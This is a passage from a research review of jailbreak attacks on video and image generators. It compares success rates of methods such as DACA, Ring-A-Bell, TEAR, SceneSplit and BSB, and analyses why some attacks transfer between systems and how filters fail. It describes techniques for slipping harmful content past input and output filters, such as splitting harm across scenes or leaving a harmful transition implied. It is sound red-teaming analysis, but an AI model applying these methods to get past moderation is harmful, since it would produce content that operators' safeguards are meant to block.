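FLIRT scored 16 to 19 points higher than the fixed prompts, and ART scored 12 to 13 points higher. Both methods beat the fixed prompts in all six categories on both generators. With 65 requests per category, some of the smaller leads could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain leads in all 24 comparisons.

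FLIRT's gains were also in different categories from Ring-A-Bell's. On HunyuanVideo, FLIRT produced 14 more successes than the fixed prompts for gore and 10 more for violence, but only 3 more for pornography. HunyuanVideo and Wan have no built-in filters to evade, so these gains came from getting the generator to produce more harmful videos.

A text filter would block about half of FLIRT's prompts, roughly the same share as for the openly harmful benchmark prompts. With the toxicity filter in front of HunyuanVideo, FLIRT's success rate could be from 9% to 51%, depending on how many of the blocked prompts would otherwise have worked. ART would lose at most 8 percentage points, so at least 45% of its prompts would still succeed, compared with at most 41% of the benchmark prompts. The same calculation for Wan gives at least 41% for ART and at most 37% for the benchmark prompts. ART should therefore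 still outperform the benchmark prompts behind a text filter of this kind, but FLIRT might not.

Extra tries may explain some of the gain, since fixed prompts are never revised. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. He and colleagues also tested prompts from Pang and colleagues' earlier study of unsafe video. Those prompts succeeded only 29–31% of the time, so FLIRT's gain over them would be 25 to 28 percentage points.

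Neither method depended much on its starting requests. When He and colleagues removed them, FLIRT still succeeded 54–55% of the time and ART 46–52%. The procedure therefore seems to work on video generators even without a list of harmful requests to rewrite. But because the test re-ran the methods, it would not show whether a prompt from an image generator works when replayed on a video generator.

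### The same attack on Kling, with very different results

DACA did far worse in another study. In *T2V-OptJail*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) took 700 prompts from *T2VSafetyBench*, 50 from each of the same 14 categories. They compared these prompts with DACA and with their own attack, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt, using the resulting video as feedback. The table gives the success rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

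| System | Benchmark prompts | DACA | T2V-OptJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 47.7% | 14.6% | 55.9% |
| Luma 1.0 | 32.9% | 10.3% | 43.0% |
| Kling 1.0 | 29.3% | 7.3% | 37.9% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 with added filters | 55.7% | 22.3% | 67.1% |

Human assessors' figures were always within five points of GPT-4o's. DACA scored 22 to 33 points below the benchmark prompts on every system. Liu and colleagues' own method, which could learn from the videos, scored only 8 to 11 points above prompts that got a single version. Some of the benchmark prompts come from image attacks, so they are not a pure plain-prompt baseline, but such prompts make up only about 15% of the full collection.

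DACA succeeded against Kling 7% of the time in Liu and colleagues' test and 33% of the time in Chen and colleagues' test. This gap probably reflects a large difference in the quality of the two teams' DACA prompts, more than differences in the model or the judge. Chen and colleagues attacked a later version, Kling 2.1 Master, and used a harsher judge that needed only one unsafe frame to count an attack as successful. Both differences should also have affected the success rates of the teams' baseline prompts, but those were fairly close, at 29% and 35%. Liu and colleagues say only that they ran DACA with its default settings.

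Results from Open-Sora may explain why the disguise didn't help. Liu and colleagues added an input filter and an output filter to the model, and 56% of the benchmark prompts still succeeded. In the published *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao and colleagues tested the same version without filters on another sample from the benchmark, and 58% succeeded. The added filters seem to have stopped very little, so DACA had almost no refusals to overcome and could only help by making the videos more harmful.

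Liu and colleagues don't separate DACA prompts that a filter blocked from those that produced harmless videos. In Jin and colleagues' image tests, most of the DACA prompts that passed the filters produced harmless images. The same loss of harmful content would explain the low success rates on video.

### When the user also supplies a picture

Many video services let users upload a picture as the first frame. An attacker can then put part of a harmful scene in the picture and the rest in the text, and each part may be harmless alone. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 392 such picture-text pairs in ten categories for *SafeGen-Bench*. In two of the categories, they tried two ways of disguising the text on three open models, using Ring-A-Bell and a plain translation into Chinese.

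The table shows the average unsafety scores GPT-4o gave the videos, not success rates. A higher score means less safe. The last column shows how often a text filter caught the prompts when Ma and colleagues tested it separately.

| Prompt | I2VGen-XL | CogVideoX | Open-Sora-Plan | Caught by text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, original | 37.2 | 70.8 | 36.4 | 35% |
| Self-harm, Chinese | 28.8 | 32.0 | 37.7 | 9% |
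| Self-harm, Ring-A-Bell | 31.3 | 40.5 | 34.4 | 13% |
| Misinformation, original | 9.2 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 0% |
| Misinformation, Chinese | 1.1 | 1.3 | 16.4 | 0% |
| Misinformation, Ring-A-Bell | 12.0 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 0% |

Each disguise lowered the score in five of six comparisons. The two exceptions were increases of less than three points, which mean little with about 40 pairs per category. The drops were largest on CogVideoX, which followed the original text best. Its videos also matched the prompts less well with the disguises, which seem to have removed some of the request. Ma and colleagues expected this kind of problem and avoided more elaborate disguises because the models followed instructions poorly.

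The disguises did help prompts get past the text filter, which caught 35% of the original self-harm prompts but only 13% of the Ring-A-Bell versions. However, the filter wasn't used when the models made the videos. A rough estimate of its effect assumes that a blocked prompt scores zero and that the filter blocks prompts regardless of how harmful their videos would be. The average self-harm score on Open-Sora-Plan would then be 24 for the original prompts and 30 for Ring-A-Bell, and on I2VGen-XL 24 and 27. On CogVideoX, the original prompts would still score higher, at 46 to 35. The same prompts could therefore fail as an attack on an unprotected model but succeed modestly on a filtered one.

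The two commercial services in the benchmark, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and Kling, have safeguards, but Ma and colleagues didn't report results for the two disguises on them. On the original prompts, Gen-3 Turbo averaged 17.1 and Kling 24.7, compared with 31.0 to 44.5 for the open models.

### Old image prompts in tests of video erasure

The clearest examples of image attacks being reused on video generators come from research on defences. To test concept erasure in video, researchers often use prompts from earlier work on images. *VideoEraser* (2025) used prompts printed in the Ring-A-Bell paper to try to generate cars and the style of Van Gogh after those concepts had been erased, because no complete set of attack prompts existed for objects and styles. *T2VUnlearning* (2025) tested HunyuanVideo with a Ring-A-Bell prompt set from earlier studies, then used an automatic detector to count frames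 that contained nudity.

*CleanVideo* (2026) shows that prompts made to attack image generators can also defeat several video defences. Under Ring-A-Bell prompts, methods that steer the generator without retraining it, including SAFREE and VideoEraser, left nudity rates of up to 58.4% on a Hunyuan model. CleanVideo's own method left a much lower rate.

That figure shows that prompts from an image study can still produce nudity on a defended video generator, but not that the attack's tuning helped. Studies usually compare these prompts with a different collection of explicit prompts, such as the human-written ones in SafeSora, rather than with plain versions of the same requests. Some of the studies may not have used tuned strings at all. *T2VUnlearning* describes its Ring-A-Bell set as short, stylised prompts for explicit artwork, which sounds more like readable requests than the gibberish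 that the search usually produces. If so, its test measured how well erasure withstands plain prompts.

### What the researchers sent to the video generators

Two more papers introduce video attacks and compare them with image attacks. *SPARK* (2025), which presents the attack that Chen and colleagues call VEIL, adapted DACA and Ring-A-Bell for seven video systems because no open-source attacks on video existed. *RunawayEvil* (2025) extended SneakyPrompt and PGJ to generators that turn a picture into a video, for much the same reason. The word "adapt" could mean that the researchers reused old prompts, wrote new ones with the old method, or changed the method to learn from videos.

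| What the video generator received | Studies |
|---|---|
| Existing prompts from image research (replay) | *CleanVideo*, *VideoEraser*, *T2VUnlearning* |
| New prompts from an image method, with no sign of feedback from videos | Miao and colleagues, Ma and colleagues |
| Prompts from image methods adapted to video, probably with feedback (re-run) | He and colleagues |
| Not clearly stated | Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, *SPARK*, *RunawayEvil* |

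Miao and colleagues screened and edited their benchmark's prompts by hand, so even the prompts in the second row were not purely the product of an image attack. Commercial services don't expose their text encoders, so Chen and colleagues must have used Ring-A-Bell strings tuned on a substitute encoder, which they don't name.

Researchers who introduce a new attack also have little reason to get the best results from an old one. Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, He and colleagues, *SPARK* and *RunawayEvil* all used other attacks as baselines for their own methods to beat. This can affect the results even if nobody does anything improper, and DACA's two scores on Kling show how much the handling of a baseline can matter. Some of the researchers behind *Two Frames Matter* also worked on VEIL, so they probably knew how to run that attack well.

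But this can't be the whole explanation, because neither Ma and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues had a new attack to promote. Ring-A-Bell still lowered most of the scores in Ma and colleagues' tests, and Miao and colleagues found a gain on Pika and a loss on Open-Sora.

DACA and SneakyPrompt are also weak on recent image generators. *Reading Between the Pixels* tested both on seven such systems, including two of Google's Nano Banana models and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using requests for pictures that contain harmful writing. Direct requests had average success rates of 29% on one set and 24% on another. DACA reached 33% and 28%, and SneakyPrompt 33% and 26%, a gain of at most about four points. That paper, too, was promoting a new attack. Still, if DACA barely helps on current image generators, its poor results on video generators may have little to do with the change of medium.

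To show whether image attacks transfer to video, a study would have to confirm that its prompts work on an image generator before trying them on a video generator. Five studies compare image attacks with plain or benchmark prompts on video generators, and none reports doing this check. When Ring-A-Bell fails on Seedance or DACA fails on Luma, the prompts may have failed to transfer, or they may not have worked on image generators either.

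## Do attacks found on one video generator work on others?

Transfer has been tested more directly for attacks designed for video. He et al. developed prompts on each of five video systems, replayed them on the other four, and found that about three quarters worked. Most other studies re-ran the attack method on each system instead of replaying the same prompts.

### What a sequence adds

A temporal attack can spread a harmful act across shots that each look harmless. *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pickpocket who approaches a pedestrian, touches the person's clothing and walks away. The prompt contains few suspicious words for a text filter to detect, and an output filter may also miss the crime. *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical output filter as sampling frames from the finished video and classifying each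 one separately.

Other attacks, such as the one in *Two Frames Matter*, leave the harmful moment for the generator to fill in. An output filter that sampled enough frames could catch that moment.

In *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment on how much combining scenes matters. They took five attack prompts of three scenes each and made 15 videos for each possible selection of scenes. A single scene gave one or two unsafe videos out of 15, a pair gave four or five, and all three gave 11. This fits the idea that the harm comes from the combination, though a longer prompt also gives the generator more detail about what to show.

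OpenAI's moderation tool gave the original pornography requests an average harm score of 0.79. The split versions still scored 0.52 when checked whole, but only 0.25 when checked one scene at a time. A text filter that checks the whole prompt therefore gets a stronger signal of harm than one that checks each scene separately.

The researchers' judges also look at sampled frames, usually one per second. When a judge calls a video unsafe, a company's output filter could in principle have reached the same verdict from the same frames. The successful attacks therefore show that the companies' filters missed harmful videos, not that frame sampling can't detect them.

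### TEAR and its replay between five systems

He and colleagues designed TEAR for developers who want to audit a video model before release. They first train a language model on pairs of prompts. Each pair contains an openly harmful request and a version that spreads the harm over a sequence of events. They keep a pair only if the new version passes text filters and produces an unsafe video. Further training then rewards the language model for prompts that look harmless and for videos that match the original request and flow smoothly. Finally, a second model uses each video and the judges' feedback to revise the prompt, until the attack works or reaches the limit on rounds.

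The replay used two open-weight models, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo, and three commercial services: Google's Veo 3.1, MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 and Luma's Ray 2. The table shows the percentage of replayed prompts that succeeded, with averages added for each source and target.

| Found on | Wan 2.2 | HunyuanVideo | Veo 3.1 | Hailuo 2.3 | Ray 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | – | 75.4 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
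| HunyuanVideo | 75.9 | – | 81.1 | 76.4 | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| Veo 3.1 | 75.4 | 76.0 | – | 77.2 | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 73.6 | 80.9 | 75.3 | – | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Ray 2 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 82.6 | – | 77.0 |
| Average | 74.2 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 76.4 |

The source made little difference, with averages between 74% and 78%. The target mattered slightly more, with averages from 73% on Ray 2 to 79% on Hailuo. If each result comes from a few hundred prompts, chance could move it by about four points either way, which could explain most of the differences between neighbouring cells.

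Prompts found on the two open models succeeded on the commercial services about 78% of the time, similar to the 76% for prompts found on other commercial services. With images, prompts found on open models did far worse on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney than on other open models. One likely reason is that TEAR checks its prompts against text filters during the search, even when the video model has no filter. Its prompts for HunyuanVideo passed each of three text filters about 96% of the time. The image attack ICER was also run against safeguards, but those were changes to the generator, so getting past them would not have helped it find prompts that pass a text filter.

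### How much the move costs

When He and colleagues used TEAR to attack HunyuanVideo and Wan directly, it succeeded on 82.3% and 80.5% of requests, respectively. Prompts transferred from other generators averaged 76.9% and 74.2%, so transfer seems to have lowered the success rate by only five or six percentage points. The drop was probably a little larger on the commercial services, since direct attacks on them succeeded about 85% of the time or more in most categories.

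The size of the loss depends on which prompts the researchers replayed, and He and colleagues don't say. If they replayed all of them, five or six points is the right figure. If they replayed only the successes, the 75.4% from Wan to HunyuanVideo applies to the 80.5% of requests that had worked on Wan:

0.754 × 0.805 = 0.61

In that case, the replay would have succeeded on at least 61% of all requests. The prompts that failed on Wan might also have worked on HunyuanVideo, so the figure could be as high as 80%. The replay would therefore have scored 2 to 21 percentage points lower than a direct attack.

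The percentages don't show how many prompts were tested. Seven of the 20 can't come from a whole number of successes out of TEAR's 390 requests. With one exception, the results for prompts from Wan and HunyuanVideo also can't come from a whole number of successes out of the 314 and 321 prompts that succeeded on those models. He et al. may have used a different sample or averaged several runs.

The matrix also has no results for rerunning prompts on the generator they came from, so we can't tell how much of the drop in success came from changing generators and how much from luck in the first round. If Wan's own prompts worked only 78% of the time on a second run, moving them to another system barely reduced their success, whereas a rate of 95% would mean that the move mattered.

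Before revision, TEAR's prompts succeeded 57–71% of the time, depending on the video system, and eight rounds of revision raised this to 83–95%. The replay averages of 73–79% fall in between, so some of the benefit of revising a prompt on one video system may carry over to another. In contrast, tuning TYPO's image prompts on a different service added little or nothing. The replayed prompts' advantage over unrevised ones could also come from selection, if He and colleagues replayed only the prompts that had succeeded.

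### What plain prompts would have scored

On the two open models, the replayed prompts did 36 to 37 points better than the fixed *T2VSafetyBench* prompts that He and colleagues also tested there. The replayed prompts beat plain prompts by about the same margin.

He and colleagues give no such baseline for the commercial services, but other studies tried benchmark prompts on the same or similar systems. Those studies cover five of TEAR's six categories: violence, gore, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. Averaged over these five, benchmark prompts succeeded 51% of the time on Veo 3.1 in Peng and colleagues' test. Lee and colleagues got 34% on Ray 2 and 35% on an older version of Hailuo. The replayed prompts' success rates were higher by about 28 percentage points on Veo, 39 on Ray 2 and 44 on Hailuo. This comparison is crude because the requests and judges differed and Lee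 and colleagues used only 20 prompts per category, but a better baseline is unlikely to eliminate differences this large.

TEAR probably did better because it left out public figures and copyright, which are among the hardest categories for every video attack tested on them. The matrix therefore doesn't show whether a prompt that produces a fake video of a politician on Hailuo would also do so on Veo.

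### Is it one shared weakness?

He and colleagues conclude that the high rates strongly indicate "a shared, fundamental weakness" in the safety of video generators. The matrix supports part of this conclusion. TEAR must mostly have found wording that works on many systems, because prompts tuned to the quirks of one system would have done much worse on the others.

But the weakness can't be the same on all five. Wan and HunyuanVideo are unfiltered, so a prompt only has to make the generator produce a harmful video. On a commercial service, the same prompt must also get past whatever filters the company uses. The five systems might share only an ability to follow a described sequence of events, and the commercial filters might fail for unrelated reasons.

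The ranking of targets fits this explanation. Veo and Hailuo were easier targets than the two unfiltered models, which would be strange if success depended mainly on weak safeguards. He and colleagues suggest that Ray 2 scored lowest because its videos follow prompts less closely. If so, generators become more vulnerable to these prompts as they get better at following instructions, and a low score may only mean that the generator follows them poorly.

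The judge, GPT-4o, could also make the generators look more alike than they are, because it both gives feedback during TEAR's search and assigns the final score. If the search finds scenes that GPT-4o wrongly labels unsafe, those scenes will count as successes on every generator that can produce them. The risk is probably greatest for disturbing content, where GPT-4's scores agreed least with people's in Miao and colleagues' study. TEAR succeeded on 61 of 65 such requests on HunyuanVideo. People could check for this problem by labelling a few hundred of the replayed videos, with equal numbers from each target.

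### Three attacks re-run on each system

Researchers tested three other video attacks on more systems, but they re-ran each method on every target instead of reusing prompts from one target on another.

SceneSplit, the attack by Lee and colleagues, divides a harmful story into scenes that each look harmless on their own. If the first version fails, a language model revises one scene and tries again, for up to 15 attempts. SceneSplit also records approaches that worked and reuses them on similar requests.

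Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced VEIL, an attack that relies more on association than on sequence. The prompt describes a neutral scene and adds sounds and a film style that often accompany a harmful event in the training data. The generator then adds the event. VEIL also revises its prompts based on the resulting videos.

Peng and colleagues' attack, BSB, describes a harmless beginning and end, and leaves the generator to produce the harmful transition. It searches mostly in text and made an average of only 2.5 videos per request on Veo 3.1.

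The table gives the success rate of benchmark or plain prompts, then that of the attack, in per cent.

| System | SceneSplit | VEIL | BSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | 33 → 78 (Veo 2) | – | 39 → 70 (Veo 3.1) |
| Sora 2 | 30 → 69 | – | 33 → 60 |
| Kling | 37 → 79 (1.0) | 35 → 58 (2.1) | 35 → 65 (1.0) |
| Hailuo | 41 → 84 | 33 → 60 | – |
| Ray 2 | 40 → 77 | – | – |
| Seedance | – | 34 → 52 | 36 → 61 |
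| Pixverse | – | 28 → 52 | – |
| LTX-Video (no filter) | 41 → 82 | – | – |
| Wan 2.1 (no filter) | – | 42 → 45 | – |
| CogVideoX (no filter) | – | 47 → 50 | – |
| HunyuanVideo (no filter) | – | 49 → 55 | – |

All three attacks beat the baseline on every system. VEIL gained 18 to 27 points on the commercial services but only 3 to 6 on the open models, so most of its effect probably comes from getting past filters. For pornography, for example, plain requests succeeded at least 98% of the time on the open models and 14% to 32% on the commercial services, where VEIL raised the rate to 82% to 94%. SceneSplit gained about as much on the unfiltered LTX-Video as on the commercial services, so it must also make the generator produce more harmful videos, as TEAR seems to do.

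SceneSplit's success rates depend partly on extra attempts. With one attempt, it succeeded on 43% of requests on Veo 2 and 56% on Hailuo, only 10 and 15 points above the benchmark prompts. On Veo 2, five attempts with a new split each time reached 46%, while five attempts that revised the same split reached 61%. Much of the gain from extra attempts therefore came from Veo's feedback, which a replay on another system would lack.

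SceneSplit also stops as soon as GPT-4o classifies a video as unsafe, so each extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm to count as a success. BSB is less exposed to this because it uses one model to guide the search and another, GPT-5, to judge the results.

VEIL's gains on commercial services are less certain than the table suggests. Ying and colleagues later tested the same default version of the attack on 210 of their 700 requests, again with equal numbers from each category. It succeeded 38% of the time on Pixverse, 48% on Hailuo and 34% on both Kling and Seedance. Those rates are 12 to 24 points lower than in the main test, a drop too large to be chance, and Ying and colleagues don't explain it. At those rates, VEIL would do no better on Kling and Seedance than plain prompts did in the main test. *Two Frames Matter* doesn't provide an independent check, because its averages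 for plain prompts, Ring-A-Bell and DACA on these services are identical to those in the VEIL paper, even though the two papers describe different judging rules.

### The same attack in another team's hands

Peng and colleagues also ran SceneSplit on Sora 2 and the first version of Kling. It succeeded on 52% of their requests on Sora 2 and 56% on Kling, compared with the 69% and 79% that Lee and colleagues had reported for the same models.

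Much of the difference comes from which categories each team tested. Peng and colleagues used all 14 categories of *T2VSafetyBench*, while Lee and colleagues left out three, including public figures and copyright. On the 11 categories both teams tested, Peng and colleagues' rates rise to 61% on Sora 2 and 66% on Kling. The remaining gaps of about 8 and 13 points could be due to the different judges, chance, or a less careful run of a rival's method.

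BSB also had more difficulty with public figures and copyright, where its success rates were 16–36% and 14–30%, compared with over 70% for violence on all four services. Lee and colleagues explain that splitting and softening a request removes the details that identify a particular person or character. Peng and colleagues add that the generator has to draw a recognisable face or logo for the attack to count as a success, which is harder than producing some violent event.

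Sora 2 had the lowest average attack success rate in both studies. The difference was largest for pornography. In Lee and colleagues' test, SceneSplit succeeded 10% of the time on Sora 2 and 35–60% of the time on the other commercial services. BSB succeeded 42% of the time on Sora 2 and 76–90% elsewhere. For illegal activities, Sora 2 was no safer than the others, with success rates of 90% for SceneSplit and 86% for BSB.

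Peng and colleagues also measured how much the temporal structure contributes. On Veo 3.1, BSB's success rate fell from 70% to 45% when the search reworded the original request instead of describing a beginning and an end. The benchmark prompts had succeeded 39% of the time, so most of BSB's gain over them depended on the temporal structure. The researchers ran this test only on Veo 3.1.

### An attacker trained on one service

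Lee and colleagues also tried RPG-RT, an attack on image generators that trains a language model to write prompts. Because training on video is expensive, they trained the model only against Veo 2, then used it on all five commercial services with up to 15 revisions per request. This tests whether the trained model transfers between services, rather than whether a finished prompt does.

| Service | Benchmark prompts | RPG-RT | Gain |
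|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 (training) | 33.1% | 61.8% | 28.7 points |
| Kling 1.0 | 37.2% | 57.7% | 20.5 points |
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 55.9% | 15.0 points |
| Ray 2 | 39.5% | 52.3% | 12.8 points |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 34.1% | 3.6 points |

RPG-RT gained most on Veo 2, the service it had trained on, and almost nothing on Sora 2. It seems more likely that RPG-RT had partly adapted to Veo 2 than that some services are harder to attack, because SceneSplit's gains were similar on all five services, at 38 to 45 points. Training RPG-RT on Sora 2 as well would show how much of the difference comes from attacking a service it hadn't trained on.

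RPG-RT lost between a quarter and nearly nine tenths of its gain when moved to other systems, while TEAR lost little in moving from Veo 3.1 to any other system. TEAR's training may have produced more general prompts, or the judge may have missed differences between systems. The two comparisons involve different systems and only one training run each, so neither is a good guide to how trained attackers behave in general.

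### Seven attacks on one small model

Fang and colleagues tested the video attacks under the same conditions and got very different results. They used only one target, the open-weight CogVideoX-5B with GPT-4o-mini as an input filter, so they did not test transfer between video systems. But they did test whether methods that did well on commercial services also do well on this target.

The paper's own method, TempQ-Jail, prepares many versions of a request and uses a trained model to predict which ones to try first. Each method could send ten prompts for each of 70 requests. The first column of the table shows how often at least one prompt produced a harmful video that matched the request. The second counts only cases where the harm also lasts for more than a few frames.

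| Attack | Success within ten tries | Success with lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| TempQ-Jail | 79.7% | 65.4% |
| T2V-OptJail | 77.1% | 57.1% |
| DACA | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| BSB | 47.1% | 38.6% |
| SceneSplit | 35.7% | 24.3% |
| *Two Frames Matter* | 27.1% | 20.0% |
| VEIL (under its later name, SPARK) | 25.7% | 21.4% |

The attacks rank in almost the reverse of their order on commercial services. DACA, an image attack, beat all four newer video attacks here, though it did about half as well as benchmark prompts in Peng and colleagues' test. Even with ten tries, VEIL succeeded about half as often as it had on an unfiltered CogVideoX in its own paper.

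For SceneSplit, VEIL and *Two Frames Matter*, 84–89% of all prompts passed the input filter but produced a safe video, so the filter was not the main obstacle. It blocked none of the *Two Frames Matter* prompts, yet only 2.2% of them produced lasting harm of the requested kind. The prompts were harmless enough to pass the filter, and CogVideoX generated what they literally described.

The set-up may have put attacks that rely on a sequence at a disadvantage. The videos lasted just over two seconds (17 frames at about eight per second), which left little time for several scenes, or for a beginning, a transition and an end. Fang and colleagues also fixed each method's list of prompts in advance, so SceneSplit could not use the feedback that had helped it so much on Veo 2. CogVideoX-5B is also a much weaker generator than Veo 3.1 or Sora 2, so it may be worse at filling in what a prompt only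 implies.

These explanations all suggest that a temporal attack works only if the generator can follow a sequence and the clip is long enough to show it. A tester who tried such an attack on a small local model with short clips, to save money, might wrongly conclude that it would also fail on a commercial service. Fang and colleagues could test this by rerunning the same prompts with longer clips. They could also add plain prompts, which the comparison lacks.

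### From video back to images

None of these video studies sent its prompts to an image generator, so there is no measured rate of transfer from video to image generators. Peng and colleagues say that replacing a harmful event with a beginning and an end works only for video, because an image generator has no transition to fill in. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with separate scenes, a single scene rarely produced an unsafe video. An image generator that drew only one scene from the prompt would probably produce unsafe images no more often. But an image generator given the full prompt might still combine the scenes into one harmful picture.

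VEIL seems the most likely of these attacks to work on image generators, because they may also have learned which events go with a certain film style, even if the sounds in the prompt affect them less. The softened wording that many video attacks use could also help with images, since image attacks have long relied on it. Testing this would require replaying successful video prompts on an image generator, along with plain requests for the same content, and checking whether any harmful pictures show the event the attacker originally asked for.

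## Why do some attacks transfer while others fail?

About three quarters of TEAR's prompts kept working when He and colleagues moved them between five video systems. Ring-A-Bell's strings worked almost perfectly on open image models but failed on commercial services. Researchers have attributed such differences to the filters, the text encoders, the generators' abilities, and similarities in training. Knowing at which step an attack fails helps in comparing these explanations.

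### Success as a product

The three-part formula for video systems also applies to image systems:

success rate = a × b × c

Here, a stands for passing the input filter, b for depicting the forbidden content and c for passing the output filter. The table gives invented values for an optimised token string and a fluent rewrite.

| | Pass input filter (a) | Depict the content (b) | Pass output filter (c) | Success rate |
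|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token string | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 8% |
| Fluent rewrite | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 34% |

Without the filters, a and c both become 1. The token string then succeeds 95% of the time and the rewrite 70%, so the token string becomes the more successful attack. With the filters on, the token string would have to pass the input filter about 44% of the time to match the rewrite's success rate.

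The same formula describes a move from system A to system B:

success on B ÷ success on A = (a on B ÷ a on A) × (b on B ÷ b on A) × (c on B ÷ c on A)

One unfavorable factor is enough to make an attack transfer poorly. The token string keeps only 8% of its successes when it moves from an unfiltered system to the filtered one in the table, even if the two generators are identical.

Each share after the first has to be measured on the prompts that passed the previous stage. Suppose half of a tester's prompts are explicit and would always produce forbidden pictures, while the other half are mild and never would. If an input filter blocks exactly the explicit half, multiplying 50% by 50% gives a success rate of 25%, but the real rate is zero. Filters tend to catch the prompts most likely to work, so multiplying separately measured shares usually overestimates the success rate.

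### The reversal in real tests

Zhang and colleagues came close to measuring this reversal on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With a text classifier and an image filter in place, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 4% of requests and their own metaphor prompts on 81%. They also tested six safeguards that change or steer the generator, without filters, and Ring-A-Bell beat the metaphors on five of them. Its lead was 8 to 15 points when a language model that can read images scored the results, and 1 to 6 points when simpler image classifiers did. By either measure, the metaphors' 77-point advantage disappeared without the filters.

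Their results also give a rough value for b. At least about 96% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts that got past a text filter produced a harmful picture, compared with 73–90% for three attacks that use a language model to write fluent prompts (DACA, PGJ and SGT). The gap is in the same direction as in the invented example, but smaller.

The figures for fluent prompts may be far too high. When people checked the pictures in Jin and colleagues' test, most of the PGJ prompts that passed the filters had produced nothing harmful. Zhang and colleagues used different requests, and they tested their automatic judge only on pictures made from harmful prompts, which shows how often it recognises harmful pictures but not how often it wrongly flags harmless ones.

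On DALL·E 3, Ring-A-Bell and the metaphors mostly failed at different steps. By the same judge's count, Ring-A-Bell failed on 20 of 40 requests, and the service returned no picture for 19 of those 20. The metaphors failed on nine requests, of which the service blocked two and produced pictures that the judge considered harmless for the other seven. Ring-A-Bell would therefore gain most from a better disguise, while the metaphors would gain more from describing the forbidden content more clearly, though that might make them easier to block.

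### Do the two systems have similar filters?

Researchers have tested filters more directly than any other explanation, because they can change the filter and keep everything else the same. Five of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested generate their prompts without using the target, so a new filter should affect only which prompts and pictures get through. The table shows the percentage of prompts that returned a picture with each filter. GuardT2I turns a prompt into a clearer version before checking it, and Latent Guard checks the prompt's encoding.

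| Attack | Keyword list | Text classifier | GuardT2I | Latent Guard | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 32 | 5 | 55 | 87 | 91 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 35 | 8 | 68 | 83 | 94 |
| DACA | 21 | 33 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| SGT | 47 | 22 | 18 | 98 | 99 |
| PGJ | 47 | 8 | 78 | 100 | 99 |

PGJ got past GuardT2I 78% of the time but past the text classifier only 8% of the time. SGT also writes fluent prompts, but it did slightly worse against GuardT2I than against the text classifier. So an attack that gets past one service's prompt check may fail against another's.

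Kharlapenko and colleagues also changed only the filter, making the moderation in front of FLUX.2 much stricter, and their attacks' success rates fell to zero. Together, these tests show that changing the filter can stop an attack from transferring. They don't measure how much of the difference between two commercial services comes from their filters, because nobody outside the companies can swap them.

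Comparisons between whole systems are weaker evidence, but they also suggest that what a filter detects matters more than whether a system has one. Miao and colleagues tested politically sensitive prompts on two systems with input filters, and GPT-4 judged 11% of Pika's videos unsafe and 70% of Stable Video Diffusion's. The researchers attribute Pika's low rate to its filter, which can detect political keywords.

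Metaphors may get past many different filters because their meaning is unclear. Zhang and colleagues asked four language models to estimate the probability that a prompt was sexual. The average estimates were 0.83–0.85 for openly sexual prompts, 0.05 or less for safe ones and 0.35–0.47 for the metaphors. The researchers conclude that even advanced language models can't reliably detect sexual content disguised as metaphor.

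That conclusion may be too pessimistic. A filter that blocked everything above, say, 0.2 would probably catch many of the metaphors and almost none of the safe prompts in this test. But a language model had made those safe prompts by removing the explicit parts of sexual prompts. Requests for classical nudes or medical drawings would be harder to separate from the metaphors, and a service might not want to refuse them.

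The effect of prompt rewriting is much less certain. A rewriter that turns every request into ordinary prose would probably destroy an optimised token string, which depends on its exact tokens, but might preserve the meaning of a fluently reworded attack. It could also make a vague metaphor more explicit, or remove the harmful part. None of the transfer studies tests these possibilities by comparing results with a rewriter on and off. DALL·E 3 combines a rewriter with several filters, so results from it can't separate the rewriter's effect from the filters'. Google lets users disable the rewriters for Imagen and Veo, so testers could send the same attack prompts to either service with and without rewriting.

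### Do the generators share a text encoder?

Ring-A-Bell and similar attacks tune their strings on CLIP, the text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion. If a string works because of how CLIP encodes it, it should work best on generators that use CLIP.

CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. It was trained on 400 million examples, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on a small image generator. Many newer generators use T5, a Google language model trained only on text, which handles grammar and word order better than CLIP does. Some use other language models, such as Google's Gemma in Lumina-Image 2.0.

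| Generator | Text encoders |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP |
| SDXL | Two versions of CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | Two versions of CLIP, and T5 |
| FLUX.1 | T5, plus a short summary of the prompt from CLIP |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | T5 |
| Wan 2.1 and 2.2 | A multilingual version of T5 |
| HunyuanVideo | A language model that can also read images, plus a summary from CLIP |

The entries for Stable Diffusion and SDXL agree with *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which tests hardened versions of CLIP, and *PROMPTMINER* (2025), which tries to recover prompts from finished images. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) shows the difference between Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX most clearly. Stable Diffusion 3 gives the generator both CLIP's and T5's encodings of every token, while FLUX gives it only T5's and uses CLIP's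 summary of the prompt for overall adjustments.

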